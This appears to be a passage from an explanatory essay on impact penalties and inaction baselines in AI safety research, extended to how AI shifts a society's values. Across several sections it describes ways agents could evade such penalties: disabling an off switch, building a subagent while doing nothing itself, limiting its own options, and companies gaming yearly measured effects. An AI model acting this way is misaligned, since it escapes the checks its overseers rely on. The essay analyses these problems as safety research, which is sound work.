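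This differs from interference in the restaurant, where the agent prevents something it did not cause. The robot caused the walks, in the sense that they would not have happened without it, but the neighbours chose to take them and nobody would consider them damage.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe an extreme version of this problem. News that an AI had done anything might spread and influence economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. If the AI can predict this, even a small action has a large impact. There may then be no penalty weight at which the AI does something useful but limited, because it either does nothing or changes a great deal.

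If the penalty left out people's reactions, an agent could avoid it by persuading a person to do something that the agent would be penalized for doing itself. According to the discussion in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, the plain inaction baseline, unlike the stepwise baseline, avoids this incentive to manipulate people.

### When small causes have large effects

This baseline is also difficult to use in environments where tiny differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The world now differs greatly from the baseline, but it would be strange to call making breakfast a high-impact action, since many minor events could have decided the election.

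In such an environment, Lindner and colleagues argue, almost everything the agent does moves the world far from the baseline, so a heavy penalty makes it do nothing. If the designers reduce the weight until the agent can act, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage, because it applies equally to the chaotic changes that follow any action. The problem is worst when ordinary actions such as moving around have these effects. It also gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, since a less capable agent would not foresee that breakfast could affect the election.

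Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to compare probabilities instead of outcomes. Suppose Alice's chance of winning is 50% if the voter eats biscuits and 50.01% if the voter eats apricots. The difference in outcomes may be a whole presidency, but the difference in probability is only 0.0001. One of their proposed penalties is

R = the maximum, over all worlds w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here V_w is a list of measurements that broadly describes world w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list is meant to include millions or billions of measurements, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some. It must exclude anything tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption.

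Lindner and colleagues support comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of no working penalty built this way. They doubt that broad measurements are enough on their own, because chaotic effects can still alter them, for instance by changing the weather. An advanced system might also start describing the world in finer detail than its designers intended.

Comparing probabilities does not help with effects that are large, predictable and unimportant. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that works out that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If the deviation measure counts the mass that has moved, killing every human would count as trivial by comparison, so someone still has to decide which differences matter.

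### Five points in the invented society

In the invented society, the deviation from the inaction baseline is 0.5t points after t years, or 5 points after ten years. This correctly describes AI's effect.

This comparison is less suitable as a penalty. No published study has tried such a penalty on a society, but the vase example suggests that if a company trained its models to keep the absolute difference small, the models could erase the 5-point difference by pushing support from 55% back to 50%.

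People might have good reason to keep the 5-point rise in support. Suppose AI-assisted treatment improved the health of 5 adults in every 100, and this experience led them to adopt the value. They have thought about the change and endorse it. The deviation from the baseline would be the same if a chatbot had tricked them into adopting the value. Pushing support back down would reverse their considered views to match a world in which they were still ill.

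The models could also move the total back to 50% by talking 5 different adults out of a value they would have held without AI. The measured deviation would then be zero, although AI had changed the values of 10 adults in every 100. By then, the society might also have passed laws that depend on the higher level of support, which is why Naiff and Goel worry about late reversals.

A truncated measure that counted only lost support would remove the incentive to push support down, much as truncation protected the vase. But it would also let AI push support to 100% without penalty.

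Reactions matter even more for a society than for a robot, because most value change is a reaction to something. Clery attributes changing British attitudes partly to more schooling, declining religion, new laws and public controversies. AI can affect values in similar ways without trying to persuade anyone. In the invented society, 1 of the 5 points might come from conversations with chatbots, 2 from changes in people's work and income, and 2 from friends whose views had already changed.

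Of the 5 points by which AI has changed the society's values, only 1 comes from AI talking people into new values. A penalty on all 5 would give a company a reason to limit people's responses to AI, for instance by training its models to steer users away from discussing how AI has changed their working lives.

### Whether anyone can work out the no-AI path

All of these figures depend on knowing the no-AI path. There is a serious argument that nobody could know that path for a society that AI has transformed. Suppose very capable AI systems run much of the economy and act on what people want, while also influencing what people come to want. To find out how values would have developed without AI's influence, an analyst would have to imagine the same society, with the same wealth and medicine, but without the AI that produces them. On this view, nobody could work out what that society's members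 would value, and people would not want to live by those values even if someone could.

This argument is strongest against a hybrid baseline that keeps AI's benefits and removes only its influence on people's minds. A society cannot have the results of AI-assisted treatment without the AI, and the benefits are often inseparable from the influence. Someone who learns from an AI tutor, for example, gains knowledge and changes their views in the same conversation. If such a baseline were possible, it would solve the problem of reactions. The adults whose health improved would be healthy in the baseline too, so their change of view would no longer count as a deviation.

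The plain no-AI path removes the benefits as well. It is at least coherent, since societies without AI existed until recently and left survey records, but a forecast based on those records becomes less accurate over time.

A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. In the invented society, support rises by 1 point a year without AI. Suppose instead that this rate is itself unstable and shifts each year by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A forecaster who starts with the right rate and assumes that it stays constant will then have a typical error after t years of

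0.2 × √(t(t + 1)(2t + 1) / 6)

| Years since AI arrived | AI's effect (points) | Typical error in the no-AI path (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 15 | 19.4 |

After three years, the effect is twice the typical error. After thirty, the effect has grown tenfold, but the error is larger. Exactly when the error overtakes the effect depends on the invented figure of 0.2, but the error eventually grows faster than the effect whenever the underlying trend wanders in this way. A real forecaster would also not know the correct starting rate.

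The argument therefore rules out precise and long-range uses of the no-AI path, but not all uses. An analyst might be able to show only that support would have been between 46% and 53% without AI. If actual support is 55%, AI still added at least 2 points. A range is enough for this conclusion, although the range may eventually become too wide to be useful.

Some judgements tolerate even more error. Marklund and colleagues call a level of performance V "η-catastrophic" if

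V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V∅

where V∅ is the expected value of the world without the agent and V⊥ is the expected value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how bad an outcome has to be. In their worked example, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so with η = 0.9 the threshold is 0.78. An error of 1 in V∅ would move this threshold by only 0.1. The more severe the catastrophe in question, the less precisely anyone needs to know the no-agent world.

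This definition is harder to apply when values change, because it assumes one fixed set of preferences for judging both worlds. If AI has changed people's preferences, an analyst must first choose between the old ones and the new ones.

If people would not want the values of a world without AI, that is a good reason not to use the no-AI path as a target, but they can still use it to estimate what AI changed. In the invented society, people can learn that AI added about 5 points and still decide to keep them.

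## Comparing with doing nothing for one step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting, as part of a method they call attainable utility preservation. Before each action, the agent compares two forecasts that start from the present state, one in which it takes the action and one in which it does nothing. The agent's earlier effects are already part of the present state, so they appear in both forecasts and add nothing to the penalty.

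Let Qᵢ(s, a) stand for the most that the agent could earn under goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued only that goal afterwards. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The denominator is the agent's total ability to pursue the goals if it does nothing. The penalty for doing nothing (a = ∅) is zero in every state, whatever the agent has done before.

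### Why putting the vase back stops paying

The inaction baseline penalizes the agent at every step after it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, and the agent can end the penalties only by letting the vase break. The stepwise baseline penalizes it once, when it takes the vase off the belt, because from the next step on, the vase is forecast to be safe whether the agent acts or does nothing.

In the simplified vase example, a whole vase counts as a deviation of 2/3 if the vase is broken in the baseline. Suppose that a predicted breakage counts as much as an actual one, and that β = 1. Rescuing the vase then brings a penalty of 0.67 points, and the agent finishes with 49.3. Putting the vase back adds another 0.67, because the vase would otherwise have stayed whole, and the agent finishes with 48.7. With the inaction baseline, the agent finished with 39.3 if it kept the vase safe and 48 if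 it put the vase back. The agent now keeps the vase safe for any β below 75, and no positive β makes it put the vase back.

Experiments support this. Krakovna and colleagues combined the stepwise baseline with eight versions of their deviation measures, and all eight passed the vase test. Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five environments, and only the one that combined the stepwise baseline, absolute differences and forecasts of later effects got the best outcome in all five.

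The stepwise baseline also changes how an agent treats people's reactions to its actions. Once the neighbours are walking along the path the robot cleared of snow, their walks are part of the default. Locking the gate would be a deviation from that default, so the robot has no reason to do it.

Researchers still use this baseline, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, from January 2025. The agent has to reach a goal in a small grid world where large water vats stand in the way, and in some versions a person is trapped in one of them. In the simplest version, with nobody trapped, adding the penalty to the agent's task reward raised the share of vats that survived from 3.8% to 99.5%. But when a vat contained a person, the penalty cut the rescue rate from 98.7% to 0.3%. The rate was high without the penalty because smashing the vat, which freed the person, was also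 a shortcut. A separate reward for helping others raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

Smashing a vat takes effect immediately, so comparing one step is enough in that environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses an attainable utility penalty. The penalty is one of five weighted terms in the goals of an agent meant to accept being switched off.

### Effects that arrive later

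The plain stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is still whole, so the agent receives little or no penalty. When the vase is about to hit the ground, it will break whatever the agent does, so the baseline also includes a broken vase.

Turner and colleagues calculate how large the error can be. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the penalty is based only on the goal of staying on. The agent could still disable the switch at the second step, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling it at the first. A comparison with being off would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their usual setting of γ = 0.996. In their experiments, the agent without longer forecasts disabled the switch under the same conditions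 as the agent with the starting-state baseline.

Inaction rollouts repair this. The agent forecasts what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at one later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a weighted average over all later moments. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing, and let Vₓ(s) be the value of state s for some goal x. The rollout value is

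RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [Vₓ(s) + γVₓ(I(s)) + γ²Vₓ(I(I(s))) + …]

which the agent can compute recursively:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(I(s))

The paper's recursive formula multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which does not match the sum. The deviation measure then uses rollout values in place of ordinary values.

Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt, and the vase breaks n steps later. If the goal has a value of 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards, the deviation is γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the deviation is 0.81 if the vase breaks after two steps, but only about 0.005 if it breaks after 50. Rollouts thus give little weight to effects far in the future, and they capture delayed effects only if the agent's model of the world is good enough.

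These forecasts can also exaggerate effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that the forecast assumes the agent does nothing after its first action, so a forecast for a jump can't include the landing. They suggest basing the forecast on what the agent will actually do. Naiff and Goel consider a related compromise, in which the agent chooses a plan for the next few steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. Within that period the comparison works like an inaction baseline, so it can reward the agent for undoing temporary changes, but it misses anything that happens later.

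### The open door and the red light

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo a harmful effect it has already set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty. This penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no penalty.

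In an invented example, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the shop, loses 1 for the extra time it takes to close the door, and loses 10 for a broken vase, even if the break is only predicted.

| Baseline | Total if the door stays open | Total if the agent closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, truncated difference | 40 | 39 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, absolute difference | 40 | 29 |
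| Inaction | 40 at most | 49 |

With an absolute difference, the agent pays twice: once for endangering the vase and again for saving it.

Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes a more serious case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent drives along a straight road to a destination. It has to accelerate to get moving, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead, where the light is red. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, even if it intends to stop. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent gets no further penalty for running the light and would probably be penalized for braking.

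The inaction baseline gives the right incentive in both cases, because it compares the outcome with what would happen if the door stayed closed or the car stayed parked. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start.

### Which effects an agent should undo

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both examples of offsetting. The stepwise baseline discourages them, while the inaction baseline encourages them.

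Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two effects by their relation to the task. The open door is a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it once it is no longer needed. The unbroken vase is a consequence of completing the rescue. Offsetting is desirable when it removes effects of the means, but undesirable when it removes the results the task was meant to achieve.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. A baseline could forbid the agent from reversing anything the completed task causes and allow it to reverse everything else. This requires a complete graph and a clear finishing point. They have no equivalent for tasks in which the agent earns rewards gradually. Another proposal restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward.

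To apply this distinction to a society, someone must decide what AI is for. If AI-assisted treatment is meant to improve health, a change in values that follows from better health is a consequence of success. If a chatbot changes people's values to keep them talking, the change is a means to the company's goal, and there is a stronger case for undoing it.

### Restricting its own choices

Stuart Armstrong found two further problems with these penalties. The first is dynamic inconsistency, which means the agent may give up reward to limit its own future choices.

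In a simplified version of his example, a robot walks eight steps to a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the robot could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The red button is seven steps away at the start, three at the halfway point, and seven at the end. With γ = 0.9, the value of being d steps from the red button is 0.9ᵈ. With the stepwise baseline, the penalties for walking closer add up to 0.9³ − 0.9⁷, or 0.25, and so do the penalties for walking away, for a total of 0.50.

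Now suppose the robot can bar itself from the red button for 14 turns without using any time. The earliest it could press the button becomes turn 15, so the value falls from 0.9⁷ to 0.9¹⁵, and the robot incurs a penalty of 0.27. The walk then adds no penalty, because no step on the route changes when the robot could first press the button. The robot has almost halved its penalty by giving up an action it would never have taken, without changing its effect on the world.

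In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong makes this criticism of the stepwise baseline and then extends it to the other two. The post's title now names only the inaction and starting-state baselines. In a follow-up, he attributes the problem to measures such as attainable utility, rather than to the new comparison at each step. These measures depend on the best the agent could do, so the agent can change the measurement by changing its own options. A deviation measure that ignores the agent's options formally avoids the problem, although the agent might still put itself into a state where some actions no longer work.

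This problem has no obvious counterpart in the invented society, because the deviation there is a difference in public support and does not depend on what AI systems could do.

### Handing the work to another agent

Armstrong's other result is more damaging. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he imagines an agent that builds a second agent, or subagent, to pursue the same task, and then does nothing at every step. Its behaviour now matches its stepwise baseline, so in a world without randomness the penalty is zero, whichever deviation measure the designers chose. The subagent can do whatever earns the most reward, as long as the first agent remains able to do nothing.

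The inaction baseline avoids this failure because it describes a world in which the first agent never built anything. If the deviation measure uses broad facts about the world, such as air pressure and share prices, the subagent's effects count in full. Measures of the agent's own abilities are less reliable. According to Naiff and Goel, a subagent doesn't help an agent avoid a penalty for losing abilities, but can help it avoid a penalty for gaining them.

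Replies to Armstrong's post argue that rollouts solve much of the problem. When the agent considers building the subagent, the rollout includes what the subagent would later do, so the penalty counts those effects in advance. Designers could also include goals that almost any subagent would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent was created.

Armstrong replies that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. A rule against gaining a power then becomes a rule against the subagent using it. In his example, the subagent is forbidden to press the red button but is allowed to acquire the ability to teleport to it. He also notes that the agent incurs a penalty only when it builds the subagent. A capable subagent could control its effects so precisely that this single penalty is smaller than the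 penalty for doing almost any useful work directly. A penalty light enough to permit useful work may therefore also permit building the subagent.

### Reviewing one release at a time

A society could apply the stepwise baseline by reviewing each AI release separately. Reviewers would start from the world just before the release, with all earlier AI systems already in use. They would compare what happens over the next year with what would have happened without the new release. This application is an inference from the research on agents.

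Suppose the invented society gets one release a year, and each adds 0.5 points to support for the value. Support is 40% before the first release and 41.5% a year later. Without the release, it would have been 41%. In the second year, reviewers start from 41.5% and compare the actual 43% with the 42.5% expected without that year's release. They find an effect of 0.5 points every year, and after ten years these effects add up to 5 points, which is the gap between the society and the no-AI path. Reviewers who subtracted the previous year's survey result from the current one would get 1.5 points each time, because they would also be counting generational change.

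Adding up the effects of the releases gives the correct total, but somebody has to do it. A regulator that approves every release with an effect below 1 point would approve all ten, and the next ten as well, without ever comparing the society with its state before the first release.

In return, each forecast covers only one year. If the underlying trend shifts randomly by 0.2 points a year, as in the earlier calculation for the no-AI path, a one-year forecast is typically off by 0.2 points. Ten such errors partly cancel, so the total is typically off by about 0.6 points, compared with 3.9 for a single ten-year forecast. However, this assumes that reviewers know at the start of each year how fast support is rising for reasons other than AI, and surveys measure only the total rise.

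Stepwise reviews would also improve companies' incentives in one respect. A company that trained its models to keep each year's effect small would have no reason to push support from 55% back to 50%, because that would count as a new change. But a review that begins only when a company releases something could miss a system that keeps changing after its release. Like Armstrong's first agent, the company would do nothing while something it had built continued to act.

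### When changes build on themselves

Now suppose that the gap between the society and the no-AI path also grows by 5% a year on its own, because people who have adopted the value persuade their friends. If gₜ is the gap after t years, then

gₜ = 1.05 · gₜ₋₁ + 0.5

which gives gₜ = 10 · (1.05ᵗ − 1).

| Years | True gap (points) | Sum of yearly readings | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
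| 5 | 2.76 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 6.29 | 5.0 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 16.53 | 10.0 | 6.53 |

Each review still finds 0.5 points. The existing gap would grow with or without the new release, so that growth is part of the baseline every year, and no review attributes it to AI.

Rollouts recover the missing points. If reviewers forecast the effect of each release through year 10, the first release counts as 0.5 × 1.05⁹, or 0.78 points, and the tenth as 0.50. All ten add up to 6.29 points. The points counted for a release depend on how far ahead the reviewers forecast. If they forecast through year 20, the first release counts as 1.26 points.

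With perfect forecasts to a shared final date, the sum would be right even if the growth were less regular. Each review compares the final outcome after a certain number of releases with the final outcome after one fewer. Adding the differences cancels the intermediate outcomes and leaves the outcome after all the releases minus the outcome after none. The differences must be signed, because with absolute differences, a release that adds 5 points and another that removes them would count as 10 points of change, although the gap is zero.

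Real forecasts are most likely to fail when the response is uneven. In the version without compounding, the main political parties might adopt the value once support reaches 53%, adding another 6 points. This would happen in year 13 without AI, but in year 9 with it. After ten years, support would be 61% instead of 50%, a gap of 11 points. The one-year readings would still add up to 5 points, because support would have reached 53% in year 9 even without that year's release.

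With perfect rollouts to year 10, the reviewers would assign 6.5 points to the sixth release, because that release brings the threshold within reach by then. But they would have to foresee the parties' decision three years ahead. If they extended the existing trend instead, they would assign the sixth release 0.5 points, the same as every other release, and the later reviews would not correct the mistake. Lindner and colleagues note that the stepwise baseline, like the inaction baseline, also works poorly where tiny differences grow unpredictably.

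The open-door problem can occur here too. In the compounding example, suppose a company uses its sixth release to stop the existing gap from growing and adds no new influence. By year 10, support would be 0.76 points lower than it would otherwise have been. With rollouts and an absolute difference, this correction counts as a larger effect than an ordinary sixth release (0.61), so a company that wanted low readings would let the gap keep growing.

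### Approving every step

A society might rely on approval instead of measurement, accepting each change in values only if most people endorse it after careful thought. Even this would arguably not be enough, because every change also alters the people who judge the next one. After many changes, each endorsed by a majority, the society could hold values that people at the start would reject even if they fully understood them. It might be impossible to say which step went wrong, just as nobody can say which grain of sand has to be removed before a heap stops being a heap.

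The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a related difficulty for individuals. A series of decisions can serve a person's lasting concerns very badly, even when the person lacks no information. Someone who still has those concerns can later regret the decisions. According to the entry, inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone who has changed so much that no lasting concerns remain. A society whose values had changed completely could be in the same position, and none of its members would then object to the change.

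The best reply is that rejection by people at the start does not show that anything went wrong. Most British respondents in 1983 did not share the view of same-sex relationships that most held in 2022, but few people now would undo the change for that reason. People learn new facts, meet people unlike themselves and notice contradictions in their beliefs, and those at the start might have reached the same conclusions after the same experiences. Giving them a veto over later changes would be another form of lock-in.

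This reply is convincing against a veto, but it depends on people having good reasons for endorsing each step. If AI systems influence both a society's values and the standards people use to judge changes in those values, a long series of endorsements is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same influence may have produced all of them. People would also need to know why each majority agreed.

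People could also look further ahead before the first step. If an AI system could predict where a series of changes was leading, it could tell people, who could then judge the end result as well as the next step, much as a rollout adds later effects to a one-step comparison. This would help only if the prediction were accurate and people could understand values very different from their own.

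## What counts as doing nothing, and who does it

The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both depend on an inaction policy, the behaviour that counts as doing nothing. Choosing this policy is easy in a small grid world, where an agent that stands still harms nobody, but harder when the agent is already controlling something. Applying these baselines to a society also requires deciding whose inaction to imagine.

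### Letting go of the wheel

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If at any point the agent did nothing, the car would crash. The stepwise baseline therefore always leads to a crash, and the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

Starting the baseline earlier helps if the car was parked when the agent began. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a system may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. Doing nothing from that moment also ends in a crash.

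The table compares the attainable utility penalty under two baselines that start at the takeover. In one the system does nothing, and in the other it follows the road. The penalty uses two goals, keeping the car whole and keeping the coffee in its cup, each worth 1 point as long as the system can still achieve it.

| What the system does | Does nothing, truncated | Does nothing, absolute | Follows the road, truncated | Follows the road, absolute |
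|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on, coffee safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives on, spills coffee | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline is a crash, the truncated measure penalizes nothing, not even a real crash. The absolute measure is worse because it penalizes careful driving most.

Researchers disagree about what the inaction policy is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues instead want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad. The second view is hard to apply to the takeover. The driver let go of the wheel because the system was going to steer, and would still be driving if nobody had switched the system on, so few people would accept that the crash happened by default.

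### Choosing a better default

Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a fix, but they warn that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. It suits a car driving to the next town, but not one that has to pull over for an ambulance. Lindner and colleagues consider asking experts to design a policy known to be safe, which takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard finding safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks.

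An expert policy also has to be good in its details, because any damage it does becomes part of the baseline. If it clips the verge on sharp bends, the agent can do the same without penalty. And experts who can specify safe driving in every situation have already written much of the detailed specification that the penalty was supposed to replace.

Two easier defaults are a simpler controller, such as the lane-keeping system of an older car, and handing control back to a human. Neither paper proposes them, so their strengths and weaknesses here are inferred. Designers can inspect the simpler controller's record on the road. But with a stepwise baseline, the controller has to take over from whatever state the agent has reached. If the agent takes corners faster than the old system can manage, the baseline again includes a crash.

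Using handover to a human as the default assumes that someone is present, awake and still able to drive, and that the designer can forecast what this person would do. The agent can also influence that forecast. If years of automated driving have left the person out of practice, the default gets worse, and a truncated measure then penalizes less of the damage the agent does.

Lindner and colleagues suggest another way to involve people. A large deviation would prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback, instead of directly reducing its reward. This could work for an agent that rearranges a warehouse overnight, but there is no time to ask when a car is about to leave the road.

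### A proof that works for any policy

Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, where nothing happens by chance, their future-tasks method gives an agent no incentive to interfere. They take the baseline policy as given.

The method imagines two agents heading for the same future task. One starts from where the real agent is now. The other, a reference agent, starts from where the baseline policy would have led after the same number of steps. The real agent earns the reward for a task only if both arrive. If they need n and n′ steps, the reward is

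γ^max(n, n′) ≤ γ^n′

An agent that has followed the baseline policy is in the same position as the reference agent, so it earns γ^n′. No other behaviour can earn more from future tasks. In the sushi restaurant, taking the dish from the diner keeps more tasks possible for the real agent but not for the reference agent, so it earns no extra reward.

This argument holds for any baseline policy, including letting go of the wheel. Under that policy, the reference agent crashes and never arrives. Any future task that needs the car or the coffee then earns nothing, whatever the real agent does to them, so the real agent has no reason to interfere or to protect the coffee. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy to future work.

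In their experiments, the agent learned the results of doing nothing from the times it had done nothing. In any state where it had not tried this, it assumed that nothing would change. This worked about as well as an exact model in the grid worlds, but it would be risky in a car, because an agent that had never let go of the wheel would assume that the car stays where it is when it does.

Chance also complicates the result. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor who knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the visitor alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the others. Averaging the baseline over both cases would give 0.9 intact vases, so the penalty for a broken vase would be 0.9 whether the visitor or the agent broke it.

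They would therefore compare the agent's world with one in which chance events turn out the same way. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator. This approach also conflicts with Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare probabilities, which deliberately averages over chance events.

### Never introduced, or switched off today

A society that relies on AI is in some ways like the moving car. If people use AI to plan hospital shifts, write software and do their schoolwork, switching it all off overnight would cause an upheaval. We would learn little from it about how the society would have developed without AI.

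"Never introduced" is an inaction baseline, which starts before AI came into use. "Switched off today" is a stepwise baseline that treats all AI systems as one agent. In the invented society, support for a value rises by 1 point a year without AI and by 1.5 points with it, and reaches 56.5% after eleven years with AI. The next table compares this figure with support in worlds where AI never arrived or where someone switched it off at the end of year 10. The sizes of the reactions are invented.

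| Imagined world | Support after eleven years | AI's apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI never introduced | 51% | +5.5 |
| Switched off, no reaction | 56% | +0.5 |
| Switched off, upheaval lowers support by 3 points | 53% | +3.5 |
| Switched off, upheaval raises support by 3 points | 59% | −2.5 |

The switch-off baseline measures only AI's influence in the eleventh year if people don't react to the switch-off. If they do react, it mostly measures the resulting upheaval, and it can even show AI's effect in the wrong direction.

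The no-agent baseline of Marklund and colleagues avoids the upheaval, because nobody relies on the agent yet when the baseline starts. For a model released this year, that baseline still includes every earlier model, so it is the right comparison for judging the new model but is no closer to a society without AI.

### When people give up AI tools

Evidence about life without AI now comes largely from people who used AI before giving it up. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a two-week randomized experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. To take part, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

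The main results, given in the title, are surprising because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that assistants may displace chances for human contact even when people use them for practical tasks.

So withdrawal can be good for people, at least for two weeks. But the researchers present their method as a way to estimate effects among existing users, which is narrower than asking what life would be like if AI had never arrived. The participants' friends and employers could still use AI. The study also missed anyone who would have wanted more than $40 a week to stop, probably including the heaviest users.

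Another experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), allows a direct comparison between losing AI and never having it, though only for one learning task. Researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for 211 undergraduates, who attended two sessions about a week apart. Students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A smaller gain remained after the researchers took AI away.

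The students kept some of what they had learned after AI was switched off, so switching it off was not the same as never introducing it. People may likewise keep a value after the conversation that led them to it. An analyst who used the students who had lost AI as the baseline would assume the remaining gain would have happened anyway, and so underestimate AI's effect.

Bans reach whole populations, but people can get around them. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a four-week national ban on ChatGPT to study the tool's effects on software development. It compares changes in the country that had the ban with changes elsewhere. Some users may have kept their access through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. If so, the measured effect would be too small. For example, if a tool changed some outcome by 10 points and 30% of its users evaded the ban, the comparison would find a change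 of only 7 points.

The three studies concern loneliness, learning and programming, and none of them shows how a population's values would change. But they suggest that an analyst should not assume that withdrawing an AI returns people to where they would have been had they never used it.

### Three developers

A ban on one product also leaves its competitors available. The result then depends on how easily people can switch.

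Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have served equal shares of the invented society since AI arrived. Their products are equally influential and together add 5 points in ten years. If any one of the developers had never entered the market, 90% of its users would have chosen one of the other two, and the rest would have gone without AI.

| Developers that never enter | Support after ten years | Difference from the actual 55% |
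|---|---|---|
| One | 54.83% | 0.17 |
| Two | 54.67% | 0.33 |
| All three | 50% | 5 |

Each developer's absence alone would have changed support by less than a fifth of a point. Those three effects add up to 0.5 points, and the other 4.5 cannot be attributed to any single developer. Removing the developers one after another does not solve this, because the last one removed is assigned 4.67 points only because of its place in the order. Averaging over every possible order assigns each developer 1.67 points, which is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but no developer could cause a change of that size by leaving.

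The results are stranger if the products differ. Suppose A and B would each add 0.4 points a year if everyone used them, and C would add 0.7. With equal shares, support still rises by 0.5 points a year, reaching 55% after ten years. If A were missing and its users split equally between B and C, support would rise by 0.55 points a year and reach 55.5%. A therefore has a measured effect of −0.5 points, although its product moves its own users towards the value. By the same method, B's effect is −0.5 and C's is +1. The three effects add up to zero, although AI as a whole has added 5 points.

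These comparisons are useful for different decisions. A developer deciding whether to leave the market needs to know what its users would do next. A legislature that could stop all three needs the figure for a world without any of them. A regulator that penalized each developer only for the difference its own absence would make would miss most of the change. If it penalized each for all 5 points, none of them could do much to reduce its own penalty.

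An analyst could choose a better inaction policy by imagining that A offered an equally useful product that did not influence the value, rather than that A never existed. Users would then have no reason to switch. With the unequal products, A and B would each account for 1.33 points and C for 2.33, for a total of 5. This resembles replacing "let go of the wheel" with "follow the road", and it has the same weakness, because someone has to define a neutral product. Researchers have used random recommendations as a default for recommender systems, but an assistant that gave random answers would soon lose its users.

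Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's too. This episode might help an analyst estimate how readily users switch, but it is a poor guide to what a society without AI would be like.

### A six-week delay

A more recent decision by Anthropic, about AI capabilities rather than values, shows how little one company's inaction may change. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls the delay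 very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low.

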